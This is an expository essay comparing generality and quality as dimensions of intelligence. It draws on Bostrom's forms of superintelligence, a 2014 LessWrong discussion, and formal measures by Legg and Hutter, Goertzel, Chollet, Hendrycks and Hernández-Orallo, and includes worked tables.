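# Generality and quality in intelligence: whether a mind gains more by handling more circumstances or by finding better solutions in each

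## What is the difference between a more general mind and a better one?

One mind can be more intelligent than another in at least two ways. It can handle more kinds of task, which is usually called generality, or find better solutions to the tasks both can handle, which is usually called quality. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but most people would call an ordinary adult more intelligent because the adult can also cook a meal or talk a friend out of a bad decision, while the calculator does almost nothing else. But people must mean more than range by intelligence, because one of two doctors who see exactly the same patients may diagnose them much better than the other. Psychologists, biologists and AI researchers all use this distinction, mostly under other names.

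AI researchers have particular reason to care about this difference, because AI systems combine generality and quality in ways that people seldom do. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do not count AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, as a superintelligence, because it is superhuman in only one domain. They describe current AI models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough. They also write that a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, but never surpassed them, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence.

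People often rank minds on a single scale that combines generality and quality. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes this view before criticising it: "narrow" systems sit at the bottom however well they do their narrow job, general intelligence of a roughly human kind comes next, and superintelligence lies beyond. Such a scale can't represent a mind that improves in quality without gaining range. In October 2014 a participant in an online reading group tried to distinguish generality from quality in one sentence, and the exchange around that sentence touches on most of the difficulties that formal treatments face.

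### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, which requires both a high level and a wide range. His third chapter distinguishes three forms by what puts them ahead, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually produce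 the others, which affects how much it matters which one comes first.

Readers had little trouble with speed but struggled with quality, because "qualitatively smarter" repeats the word it should explain. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), the post that introduced the chapter to the reading group, one member complained that the definition is circular and would have preferred "the ability to solve problems of vastly higher complexity". The entry *Quality superintelligence* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, still uses much the same definition. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a rebuttal of Bostrom's argument, argues more broadly that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify.

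Grace illustrated the complaint with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, and ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit faster than one. It is much less clear what it would mean to multiply someone's quality by ten, partly because a system can get better in several different ways. Grace also could not say how search time would change with IQ.

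Bostrom explains quality through comparisons rather than a measure. He compares humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental faculty with people who lack it. People with congenital amusia, for example, generally get by well enough but cannot recognise or hum a simple tune. A quality superintelligence might have faculties that all humans lack. Grace inferred that such a mind can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, but need not be better or faster at the tasks humans can do. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) similarly describes a quality superintelligence as one that "does what humans can't".

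On that reading, quality starts to look like generality, since the mind's advantage lies in tasks outside the human range. Trazzi and Yampolskiy blur the two further when they suggest that an AI with a permanent offline copy of Wikipedia would be "qualitatively superintelligent" because it would have direct access to all human knowledge. Most people would call that breadth. *Human ≠ AGI* argues that a truly general intelligence could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, so artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are the same thing by definition.

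### The thread of October 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, ran the reading group on the discussion site LessWrong. According to the announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, each weekly post would contain Grace's summary of about half a chapter, with notes and questions, and the group would discuss it in the comments. She posted the instalment on Bostrom's third chapter on 14 October 2014, and LessWrong's *reading group* listing shows 114 comments under it.

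In her notes, Grace shifted the question slightly, from what forms a superintelligence might take to "what kinds of better can intelligence be?" She compared this to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Likewise, a system can do the same intelligent things faster or do more intelligent kinds of things. Collectives seemed to her mostly a means to one or the other. That leaves speed and quality, and the comparison makes quality look simple, since it is just whatever makes one cake better than another.

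A commenter then asked how an intelligence of higher quality differs from a more general one. One answer was that perhaps a more general intelligence can do well "in a wider variety of circumstances", while a higher-quality one "can do better in those circumstances", and does so "by seeing better solutions etc rather than just being faster".

Under this proposal, the baker becomes more general if she learns to make bread in addition to cakes. She gains in quality if her cakes improve, and she gains neither generality nor quality if she makes the same cake in half the time. "Quality" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in Bostrom's book. On Grace's summary of the book, a mind that could do what no human can, but was no better than humans at everything else, would be a quality superintelligence. Under the October 2014 wording, it would be a more general mind. This seems clearer, but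 it departs from the book that the group was discussing.

The word "just" in the last clause means that a better mind can also be faster, but its speed does not count towards its quality. Elsewhere under the same post, members of the group argued about whether anyone can separate speed from quality.

One commenter proposed a test to distinguish a faster mind from one that finds better solutions. As a mind gets steadily faster, the time it needs for each task falls steadily, but as its solutions get steadily better, the time it needs for certain tasks drops all at once. The example came from approximation algorithms, which settle for a nearly best answer when the best one would take too long to find. One such task is to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A quick program might guarantee a result within 20% of the maximum. If it ran a tenth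 faster, it would deliver the same guarantee a little sooner. If it instead guaranteed a result within 15%, anyone who needed a split that good and had only slow methods could now get one quickly. According to the commenter, machine learning has both kinds of progress, since some changes reduce the error a system can reach and others let it reach a similar error sooner.

A reply gave cases in which better quality is hard to separate from greater speed or quantity. A search that takes time proportional to *n* log *n* instead of *n*², where *n* is the number of items, is only faster, but an engineer who uses it to look through possible designs may well find a better one. Conversely, an adaptive clinical trial, whose rules let investigators change course as results come in, looks like an improvement in quality, but investigators using a conventional design can match it by running more trials.

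These cases show that greater speed can lead to better solutions. Speed and quality are still different, because we can fix the time allowed and compare the solutions. A more radical argument, that any mind able to follow a program can in principle solve everything computable, is as much a problem for generality as for quality. But any comparison of quality has to specify the time limit. A programmer can in principle prove that her code has no errors, but a commenter pointed out that the proof takes so much effort that it is usually better to skip it and fix the mistakes later. A mind with a dedicated faculty for modelling code, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a "codic cortex", would avoid those mistakes in the first place. Given an afternoon, it would write better programs than she would, though much of the difference might disappear if there were no time limit.

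Other members of the group answered the original question differently. One suggested that quality can normally be measured, for example by the probability of success, the score of a solution to an optimisation problem, or the ability to win at a game. People can improve a system continuously against such a measure, but there is often no comparable measure for generality. The commenter conceded that this was at best a difference of degree. It is also a claim about how people measure the two properties, and it could be true whatever the properties themselves are like.

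One way to measure generality is to list tasks and count how many a thing can contribute to, as one participant did in a discussion of *Horizontal vs vertical generality*. If the tasks are inventing and deploying a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and being a cat that catches mice and raises kittens, a cat scores 1, a calculator 2 and a superintelligence 3. Few people would accept that a calculator is more general than a cat. It scores higher because the list is short and it is easy to "contribute to" a skyscraper. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, which is close to the wording of 2014, and concedes that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality.

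Another member of the group held nearly the opposite view, that quality is the vague property. Engineers routinely measure how fast computers are, how many there are and how much computing power they have. They have no such measure of how well a computer handles language, so that gets called "qualitative". On this account, quality is a "grab-bag" for every improvement that nobody measures simply and directly, and is a less natural category than generality.

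The two answers conflict less than they seem to. The measures of quality all apply to particular tasks, such as winning at chess. Nobody has a number for the quality of a mind as a whole, and combining the separate measures into one would require deciding how a chess victory compares with a correct diagnosis. That decision also requires a list of tasks, so measuring the quality of a whole mind involves the same problem as measuring its generality.

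Another answer distinguishes the two by how the mind works internally. A higher-quality intelligence might use better heuristics and harder concepts than humans do, recognise more complex relationships, plan through more layers of contingency and weigh its options with less bias. A more general one "might simply have more hardware dedicated to general computation", however it used that hardware. But these are possible causes of quality and generality, and each could produce the other effect. Extra hardware could go into finding better chess moves without widening the mind's range, and better concepts often do widen it.

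Examples from the thread could support this objection. To make quality more precise, a commenter listed historical advances that most people would accept as improvements in it, including the number zero, calculus and Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence). Calculus gave people better answers to old problems and also let them attempt problems they could not have attempted before. The commenter was unsure whether to add discoveries about the world, such as general relativity or the structure of DNA, and found the line between these and the mathematical tools somewhat arbitrary.

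Finally there was the deflationary response. One comment said flatly that its writer could not think of any argument that depends on the distinction.

### Four skills

The most useful contribution to the thread was an example in which only four skills exist, A, B, C and D, and a person can be low (0), mediocre (1), high (2) or very high (3) in each. Someone starts with A at 0, B at 1, and C and D at 2. What would it mean for this person to generalise?

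The commenter thought generalising could mean two things. It could mean removing weak points, which the commenter called "plug-the-gaps" generalisation. Raising A to 2 would then add more generality than raising C and D to 3. It could also mean finding improvements that help with as diverse a range of problems as possible, which the commenter called "spread-the-love" generalisation. Raising C and D would then add more, because it improves two skills instead of one.

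| | A | B | C | D | Total | Skills at 2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 of 4 |
| A rises to 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 of 4 |
| C and D rise to 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 of 4 |

Both changes add two levels in total, so they differ only in where the improvement goes.

It also gives the 2014 proposal an exact vocabulary. Each skill is a *circumstance*, meaning a task or situation in which an agent can do better or worse. An agent's *profile* is the list of its levels, shown as one row of the table. *Coverage* is the share of circumstances in which the agent reaches a stated level, which is what the proposal means by generality. *Quality* is how good the agent's solution is in a given circumstance, regardless of how fast the agent finds it. *Speed* is how quickly the agent reaches a solution of a given quality. The levels in the example must measure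 quality alone, since otherwise a "very high" level might only mean that someone does the same work faster.

If "doing well" means reaching level 2, raising A takes coverage from a half to three quarters, while raising C and D leaves coverage at a half and improves quality in two circumstances. The proposal therefore counts raising C and D as a gain in quality, though the source of the example allows calling it a kind of generalising. If the level is 3 instead, raising A adds nothing to coverage, while raising C and D takes it from zero to a half. A claim that one mind is more general than another is therefore incomplete without a stated level.

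*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) draws two profiles as radar diagrams, each with twenty domains arranged around a centre and a circle marking human performance. The line for a hypothetical superintelligence is outside the circle in all but three domains. The other line is for a "savant", the paper's word for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. It is outside the circle in two domains. With human performance as the stated level, coverage is the share of domains in which the line is outside the circle, and quality in any one domain is how far out the line goes there. In March 2023 another LessWrong user, who had found the old thread, called the two directions "wide" and "tall" and thought that Bostrom's word "quality" arguably fitted both.

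The example also offers an answer to the commenter who could think of no argument that depends on the distinction. Suppose the person with the four skills has time for only one of the two programmes of practice. Both lead to a total of seven, so the choice depends on how one scores a whole profile, particularly on whether a third level in C and D can make up for having almost no A.

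## How do definitions of intelligence combine coverage and quality?

An *aggregation rule* is a formula that turns a profile into one score, such as the average, the lowest level or the highest level. Most definitions of intelligence contain one, because people want a single number to rank systems or plot progress. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that levels of intelligence must be put in a single order before anyone can claim that intelligence grows exponentially. A few definitions report breadth separately from quality, though they define breadth in different ways.

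### Adding up every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave machine intelligence its best-known formal definition. They took informal definitions from experts on human intelligence and condensed them into one phrase, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". How well the agent achieves its goals is a matter of quality, and the range of environments is a matter of coverage. Their formula puts both into a single sum:

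Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here Υ is the "universal intelligence" of the agent π, and μ is an environment, which determines what the agent observes and what reward follows each action. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

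In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one wins half the time, and a player who always guesses two wins a quarter of the time. The first player therefore has the higher V, and the two differ only in quality.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because equal weights over infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1. They favoured simple environments so that agents that prefer simple explanations would score higher on average. Intelligence tests reward much the same preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next. Rewarding good inference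 is a sensible reason for the weights, but it has little to do with breadth.

An example with two hypothetical agents shows how the sum combines coverage and quality. Suppose only four environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. One agent, a specialist, earns the maximum reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. The other, an all-rounder, earns half the maximum in all four.

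| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Weighted sum | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two agents tie, so the score doesn't show which one is the specialist. If the specialist had mastered environment 4 instead, it would have scored 1/8. So specialists score low mainly when their speciality takes a long program to describe. For example, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue does nothing else, whereas the table helps at least a little in almost every environment.

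Most people would agree with that ranking, but the formula produces it by giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, not by counting environments. One environment with a 10-bit description weighs as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions. An agent that had mastered only the first environment would score the same as one that had mastered only the other 1,024, though by any ordinary count the second agent has far more range.

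Legg and Hutter also improve their simple learner in two steps, which happen to resemble the two kinds of gain. A longer memory lets the agent exploit an environment that gives reward only when it alternates between two actions, a pattern its original table could not represent. The ability to plan one step ahead then helps it on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom for ever earns a total reward of 1/16, while climbing and sliding in turn earns 1/3. The longer memory lets the agent handle a new kind of pattern, while planning finds a better solution where it was already earning some reward. In the formula, both appear only as increases in Υ. These agents are easy to compare because each new one generally does at least as well as the one before it, but Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

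V reflects how fast an agent learns as well as the quality of its solutions, but not how long it computes. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards count, which each environment sets within the limit on total reward. In practice, anyone who applies the definition has to approximate K, because no program can compute it exactly.

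### Generality as an average

A more recent paper, *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), keeps the sum but argues that evaluators should ask how general a language model is instead of how intelligent it is. One reason is that models that do well on abstract puzzles are not reliably the ones that people prefer or that do best on practical tasks. The paper defines generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which means scoring the model from 0 to 1 on each task, weighting each score by how likely the task is to come up, and adding the results. The main attraction of this definition is that it needs no fixed list of important tasks and no hidden trait called intelligence.

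But an average does not measure breadth separately from quality. In their thought experiment, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and one engineer prepares only for handball and badminton. Suppose that engineer's robot scores 0.9 at both and 0 at polo, while a colleague's robot scores 0.6 at all three. If each sport is equally likely, both robots average 0.6 and are equally general by the definition, though one of them cannot play polo. If the specialist's handball score rose to 1.0, it would count as the more general robot. With the original scores, if half of all matches were polo, the specialist's average would fall to 0.45 even though the robot had not changed.

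A very high average does imply broad coverage. If no score can exceed 1, a model with an average of 0.95 must score at least 0.5 on at least 90% of tasks, because more low scores would pull the average below 0.95 even if all its other scores were perfect. An average of 0.6 guarantees a score of at least 0.5 on only 20% of tasks, though the model may reach that score on all of them. The average therefore constrains breadth least in the middle of the scale, where most comparisons between imperfect systems take place.

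In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) raised the same worry about benchmarks that collect hundreds of tasks to discourage specialisation. An agent can still beat the best existing methods on average by specialising in some of the tasks and improving on none of the others. Dhar and colleagues accept the general point and note that two systems with the same mean can behave quite differently, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore adapt a second measure from Hernández-Orallo's later work, based on how success is spread over levels of difficulty. They also call this a measure of generality, so the word has two meanings in their paper.

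### Breadth as a number of its own

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a separate measure of generality. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he adapted Legg and Hutter's sum so that its user can choose how likely each environment and each goal is, and added a measure of "degree of generality" meant to distinguish general from narrow AI. His later review, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), gives a formula for what he calls "intellectual breadth" and describes it as "largely orthogonal" to how capable a system is.

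Breadth is calculated over contexts, each of which combines an environment, a goal and a period of time. The score for each context is the agent's expected reward per unit of computing resources, multiplied by the context's weight. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives shares that add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. In bits, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share for each context. An agent whose success is spread equally over four contexts has a breadth of 2 bits, and one that succeeds in a single context has a breadth of 0.

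The four skills from the LessWrong thread show how this differs from an average and from coverage. The table treats the levels as amounts of success, weights the skills equally and ignores computing resources.

| | Levels in A, B, C, D | Average | Skills at 2 or above | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1.25 | 2 of 4 | 1.52 bits |
| A rises to 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 1.75 | 3 of 4 | 1.95 bits |
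| C and D rise to 3 | 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.75 | 2 of 4 | 1.45 bits |

The average is the same for both programmes of practice, while entropy is clearly higher for the one that fills the gap. But entropy also falls below its starting value when C and D improve, even though the person has not become worse at anything. Entropy depends only on each skill's share of the total, so every gain in an area of strength makes the agent look narrower. For the same reason, someone at level 1 in all four skills and someone at level 3 in all four both have the full 2 bits. Because the formula uses reward per unit of computing, an agent that was equally good at everything would count as less broad after halving the computing it needs for chess.

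Goertzel's formula for intellectual breadth separates breadth from quality, but it measures how evenly an agent's capability is spread. Coverage, by contrast, never falls when an agent improves, and it ignores any success below the stated level. An agent that is equally incompetent everywhere has high entropy but low coverage, so intellectual breadth is of little use without a measure of capability beside it.

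### Grids and levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid by performance and generality. It defines generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*), so a task counts toward coverage only if the system does it well enough. Narrow systems are built for one task or a limited set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Performance has five levels above zero. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, and "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, for example, is classified as a narrow system at the virtuoso level.

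For general systems, the "performance" side of the grid also depends on coverage, because a competent general AI must reach the 50th percentile across most tasks. Suppose we rated the person with four skills in this way, by the highest level they reach in more than half of their skills. They start at level 1. Raising A to 2 would bring the rating up to 2, while raising C and D to 3 would leave it at 1. The rating can therefore rise when a gap is filled but stay the same after large gains in quality. A footnote in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel even calls the higher performance levels "higher levels of generality", which may be a slip, though the grid makes the two easy to confuse.

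Their main criticism is that generality comes in degrees, so a division into narrow and general is too coarse to forecast a system's effects. They propose five levels above zero instead. An agent at the first level can master one task, such as a single game, and an agent at the second can master a family of related tasks, such as board games. An agent at the third works across domains that need different cognitive abilities. The fourth level covers most human cognitive domains, and the fifth covers all of them. They place AlphaGo at the first level and Waymo's self-driving car at the second. They place the language models ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the third, although they credit Claude with stronger reasoning.

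That shared rating shows that the scale can hold breadth fixed while quality changes, but the scale doesn't specify a level of performance. The lower levels require "mastery" and the higher ones require an agent to operate successfully, without defining how well it must perform. ChatGPT-3.5 qualifies for the third level because it can complete tasks such as translation and giving advice, which is a much weaker condition than mastering them. Their other three scales (autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity) don't measure performance quality either. A mediocre Go program that played without supervision would probably get much the same four ratings as AlphaGo. This matters less for their purpose, governance, because they expect a highly specialised agent to cause trouble mostly within its own field, while a general one can spread risks from one sector to another.

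*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines coverage and quality in a single score. It defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. The score covers ten domains, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each domain contributes up to 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI.

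The equal weights are meant to favour breadth, and the limit on each domain also does this. A system far beyond any human at mathematics still gets only 10% for it, so further gains there can't make up for a missing memory. Below the limit, strengths and weaknesses offset each other completely. Full marks in five domains and none in the other five give 50%, and so do half marks in all ten. The *compensability* of an aggregation rule is the extent to which it allows this offsetting. An average that penalises weak spots would score the even profile higher.

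Hendrycks and colleagues tested narrow abilities one at a time so that a system could not hide a weakness by solving a broader task some other way, but adding the scores together can hide the weakness again. Only a score of 100% requires both versatility and proficiency. Speed is one of the ten domains, so the total combines versatility, proficiency and speed, which the 2014 proposal tried to distinguish. The published scores include the ten separate results, which are more informative than the total for comparing breadth with depth.

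### Coverage as the ability to learn

These definitions mostly assess what a system can currently do, although Legg and Hutter's V also takes learning into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks. For each task, his measure sets a level of skill and assesses how far the system had to generalise beyond what it had already met to reach that level. It then compares this with the knowledge and experience the system needed. The final score is an average over the tasks in scope, weighted by how much each task matters.

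Under Chollet's definition, a program that needed a thousand practice games to learn chess is more intelligent than one that needed ten million to reach the same level, provided that both started with the same built-in knowledge. Coverage becomes the range of tasks that a system could learn efficiently, regardless of what it can do now. A newborn baby therefore has wide coverage, even though it can do almost nothing yet. The definition still averages over tasks, so fast learning in one area can compensate for slow learning in another.

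Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly advise readers on the If Anyone Builds It website to judge generality by how much something learns, not how much it knows. They compare two people new to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her three routes, but Beth can drive anywhere in town and could even help to design the streets of another one. Testing them only on Alice's routes would miss Beth's broader ability.

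How general AlphaGo is depends on whether we judge the trained program or the method that produced it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the trained program as narrow as an agent can be without being useless, because it plays only Go. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the algorithms behind it more general than Deep Blue's, because a variant of them went on to break records in chess and also did well at Atari video games. Hernández-Orallo makes the same distinction for game-playing AI, where a general technique may still have to learn from scratch when a game changes slightly. People seldom need this distinction for humans, because the same person learns the skill and then uses it. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if someone had changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would have needed its engineers to adapt it.

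A measure based on learning needs a limit on experience, much as a comparison of quality needs a limit on time. Many people can learn surgery in ten years, but hardly anyone can in an hour. Chollet's definition divides by experience to account for this, though someone still has to choose which tasks are in scope.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers are even further from defining generality than from defining intelligence. In their view, the missing formal theory would need a way to quantify environments and challenges. Legg and Hutter's formula, which they mention in a note, does quantify environments, but it uses description length, which nobody can reliably compute, and it can give one simple environment as much weight as a thousand harder ones combined. The formulas of Goertzel and of Dhar and colleagues leave the weights to whoever applies them, so two people who agree on everything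 a pair of minds can do may still disagree about which is more general.

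## Can coverage and quality be measured separately?

Dhar and colleagues adapted their measure of generality from *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), the most developed attempt to describe a single agent with two separate numbers, capability and generality. Capability is roughly how difficult a task the agent can manage, and generality is how reliably it manages all easier tasks. A savant who solves some very hard problems but fails at trivial ones could have high capability and low generality. An assistant that does every simple chore and nothing harder would have low capability and high generality.

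Psychologists have a statistic for general intelligence, the general factor or *g*, but it summarises how scores on different tests correlate across a population. A population with a strong general factor can still include a few extreme specialists. The problem is worse for AI systems, which have no natural population. Anyone can add a thousand copies of one odd program to a study and make all the other programs look like exceptions.

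Variation in an agent's scores from task to task is an unreliable measure of generality, because even a perfect all-rounder does better at easy tasks than at hard ones. The result also depends on how one groups the tasks, and it assumes that a mark of 0.75 means the same thing in two different tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore begin with the difficulty of the tasks.

### From a curve to two numbers

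Each task needs a difficulty, *h*. Researchers can derive it from a feature of the task, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember, or from other agents' results, so that a task is hard if few of them solve it. If they use a feature of the task, adding agents to a study can't change the other agents' scores.

The next step is to plot the agent's average success at each difficulty, ψ(h), on a scale from 0 to 1. For most agents this curve falls from left to right. *Capability*, Ψ, is the area under it:

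Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Capability has the same units as difficulty. Someone who solves every maze up to difficulty 12 and none beyond it has a capability of 12. Adding fifty easy questions to a test would raise most people's average scores but leave their curves, and so their capability, roughly unchanged.

The second number depends on which tasks the agent solves. H is the mean difficulty of its successes, with every level of difficulty given equal weight:

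H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh

If an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond, H is exactly half its capability. An agent with the same capability that misses easy tasks and solves harder ones has a higher H. *Spread*, S, measures how far H exceeds that minimum:

S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

The square root puts spread in units of difficulty too. *Measured generality*, which the paper simply calls generality, is 1/S.

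Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10. The table compares four agents that all have a capability of 5.

| What the agent solves | H | Spread | Measured generality | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 2.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Everything at 0, falling steadily to nothing at 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.35 | +0.82 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
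| Only tasks harder than 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the agent that solves half of everything, 2H − Ψ = 10 − 5 = 5, so its spread is √(5 × 5) = 5. For the agent that solves only the harder tasks, 2H − Ψ = 15 − 5 = 10, so its spread is √(5 × 10), or about 7.1.

The last column contains a normalised version, γ, which runs from −1 to +1 and makes it easier to compare tests that use different difficulty scales. If *q* is the highest difficulty, an agent that succeeds equally often at every level has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), which is 25 in this example. The largest possible squared spread is twice that. The formula measures how far an agent is from the middle case:

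γ = −√((S² − Ψ(q − Ψ)) / (Ψ(q − Ψ)))

The square root has to keep the sign of the fraction inside it. For the agent that solves everything up to 5, the fraction is (0 − 25)/25 = −1, so γ is +1. An agent that guesses at random scores about 0. Agents that score below 0 do worse on easy tasks than on hard ones, and the paper calls them "abstruse".

The square root also makes small departures from 0 look larger. In squared spread, an agent with a γ of 0.31 is only about a tenth of the way from equal success at every difficulty to a perfect cut-off.

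An agent with perfect measured generality is easy to predict, because if it solves one task, it also solves every easier one. The more capable of two such agents therefore solves everything the other does. An agent can also gain capability without losing generality. If the agent in the top row learned to solve everything up to 7, its capability would rise to 7 and its spread would remain 0. So the two numbers can vary independently in principle, though this doesn't show that they do in real agents.

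### Results from people, animals and programs

In one experiment with people, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 participants 23 of Elithorn's mazes, in which a player has to find the route across a lattice that collects the most yellow dots. They based difficulty on features such as maze size and dot density. Normalised generality averaged 0.31, and its correlation with capability was only 0.03. A person's capability was therefore almost no help in predicting how consistently they had solved the easier mazes.

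About 13% of the players scored below 0. They may have used strategies that suit some hard mazes but fail on some easy ones, such as always collecting the nearest dots or staying in the middle. In a factor analysis of the same data, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, so there was no dominant general factor. Some individuals still had very high measured generality, which is good evidence that this measure is distinct from *g*.

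The correlation of 0.03 is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 23 mazes, one or two careless mistakes on easy ones can change a player's measured generality a lot, and such random variation pushes correlations towards zero. The mazes' difficulties also ran from 8.9 to 19.4, although the paper recommends including tasks so easy that everyone solves them.

Letter series, in which the solver continues a sequence of letters or fills in a missing one, show more clearly that capability and generality can differ. The researchers compared 48 people with 12 programs and measured difficulty with Levin's Kt, which combines the length of the shortest program that produces a series with the time that program takes to run. Two of the 12 programs looked only for arithmetic progressions, in which each letter is a fixed number of places after an earlier one. Their capabilities were very good, between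 11 and 12, but they were less general than most of the people. They could solve difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed at simple series of other kinds.

The programs also show how luck can affect the measure. Six of them gave the same letter every time, and all but one of these had low generality, as they should. The exception always answered "a", which was the right answer to a few easy problems. Among the 48 people, mean normalised generality was 0.45 and its correlation with capability was 0.36, so more capable people also tended to be more consistent.

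Generality and capability were hardest to separate in a test of object recognition, where they had a correlation of 0.92. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which the subject saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear images showed the same object. They compared 1,472 people, five macaques and six artificial neural networks, treating the people as one group and the macaques as another.

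They suspect that the design of the experiment caused much of this. The range of difficulties was small, so a highly capable group had few failures left, mostly on the hardest images, and its curve was bound to look like a sharp cut-off. There were also only eight points to correlate. The results on the easiest images are more informative, because people and macaques always scored above 60% on them and none of the networks did, even though guessing would have scored 50%.

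Measuring generality can also test an assumption behind another score. In the odour span task, a rat has to pick out a new smell from those it has already met, and researchers usually count how many times in a row it succeeds before its first mistake. Using that score assumes that a rat remembers every smell up to some limit and fails beyond it. But ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells showed no sharp limit. Their mean normalised generality was only 0.28, and most succeeded about equally often at every difficulty.

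The most awkward result for the measure comes from the iris data, a standard machine-learning exercise in which a program sorts 150 flowers into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The researchers compared 419 classifiers using two definitions of difficulty. A flower is hard under the first definition if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to another species, and under the second if a decision tree needs many conditions to classify it.

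| | Difficulty from similar flowers | Difficulty from a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable classifier | Neural network | Linear discriminant |
| Most general classifier | Decision tree with naive Bayes | Support vector machine |

Both columns cover the same flowers and classifiers, but changing the definition of difficulty changed which classifier was best on each measure and whether the more capable classifiers tended to be less general.

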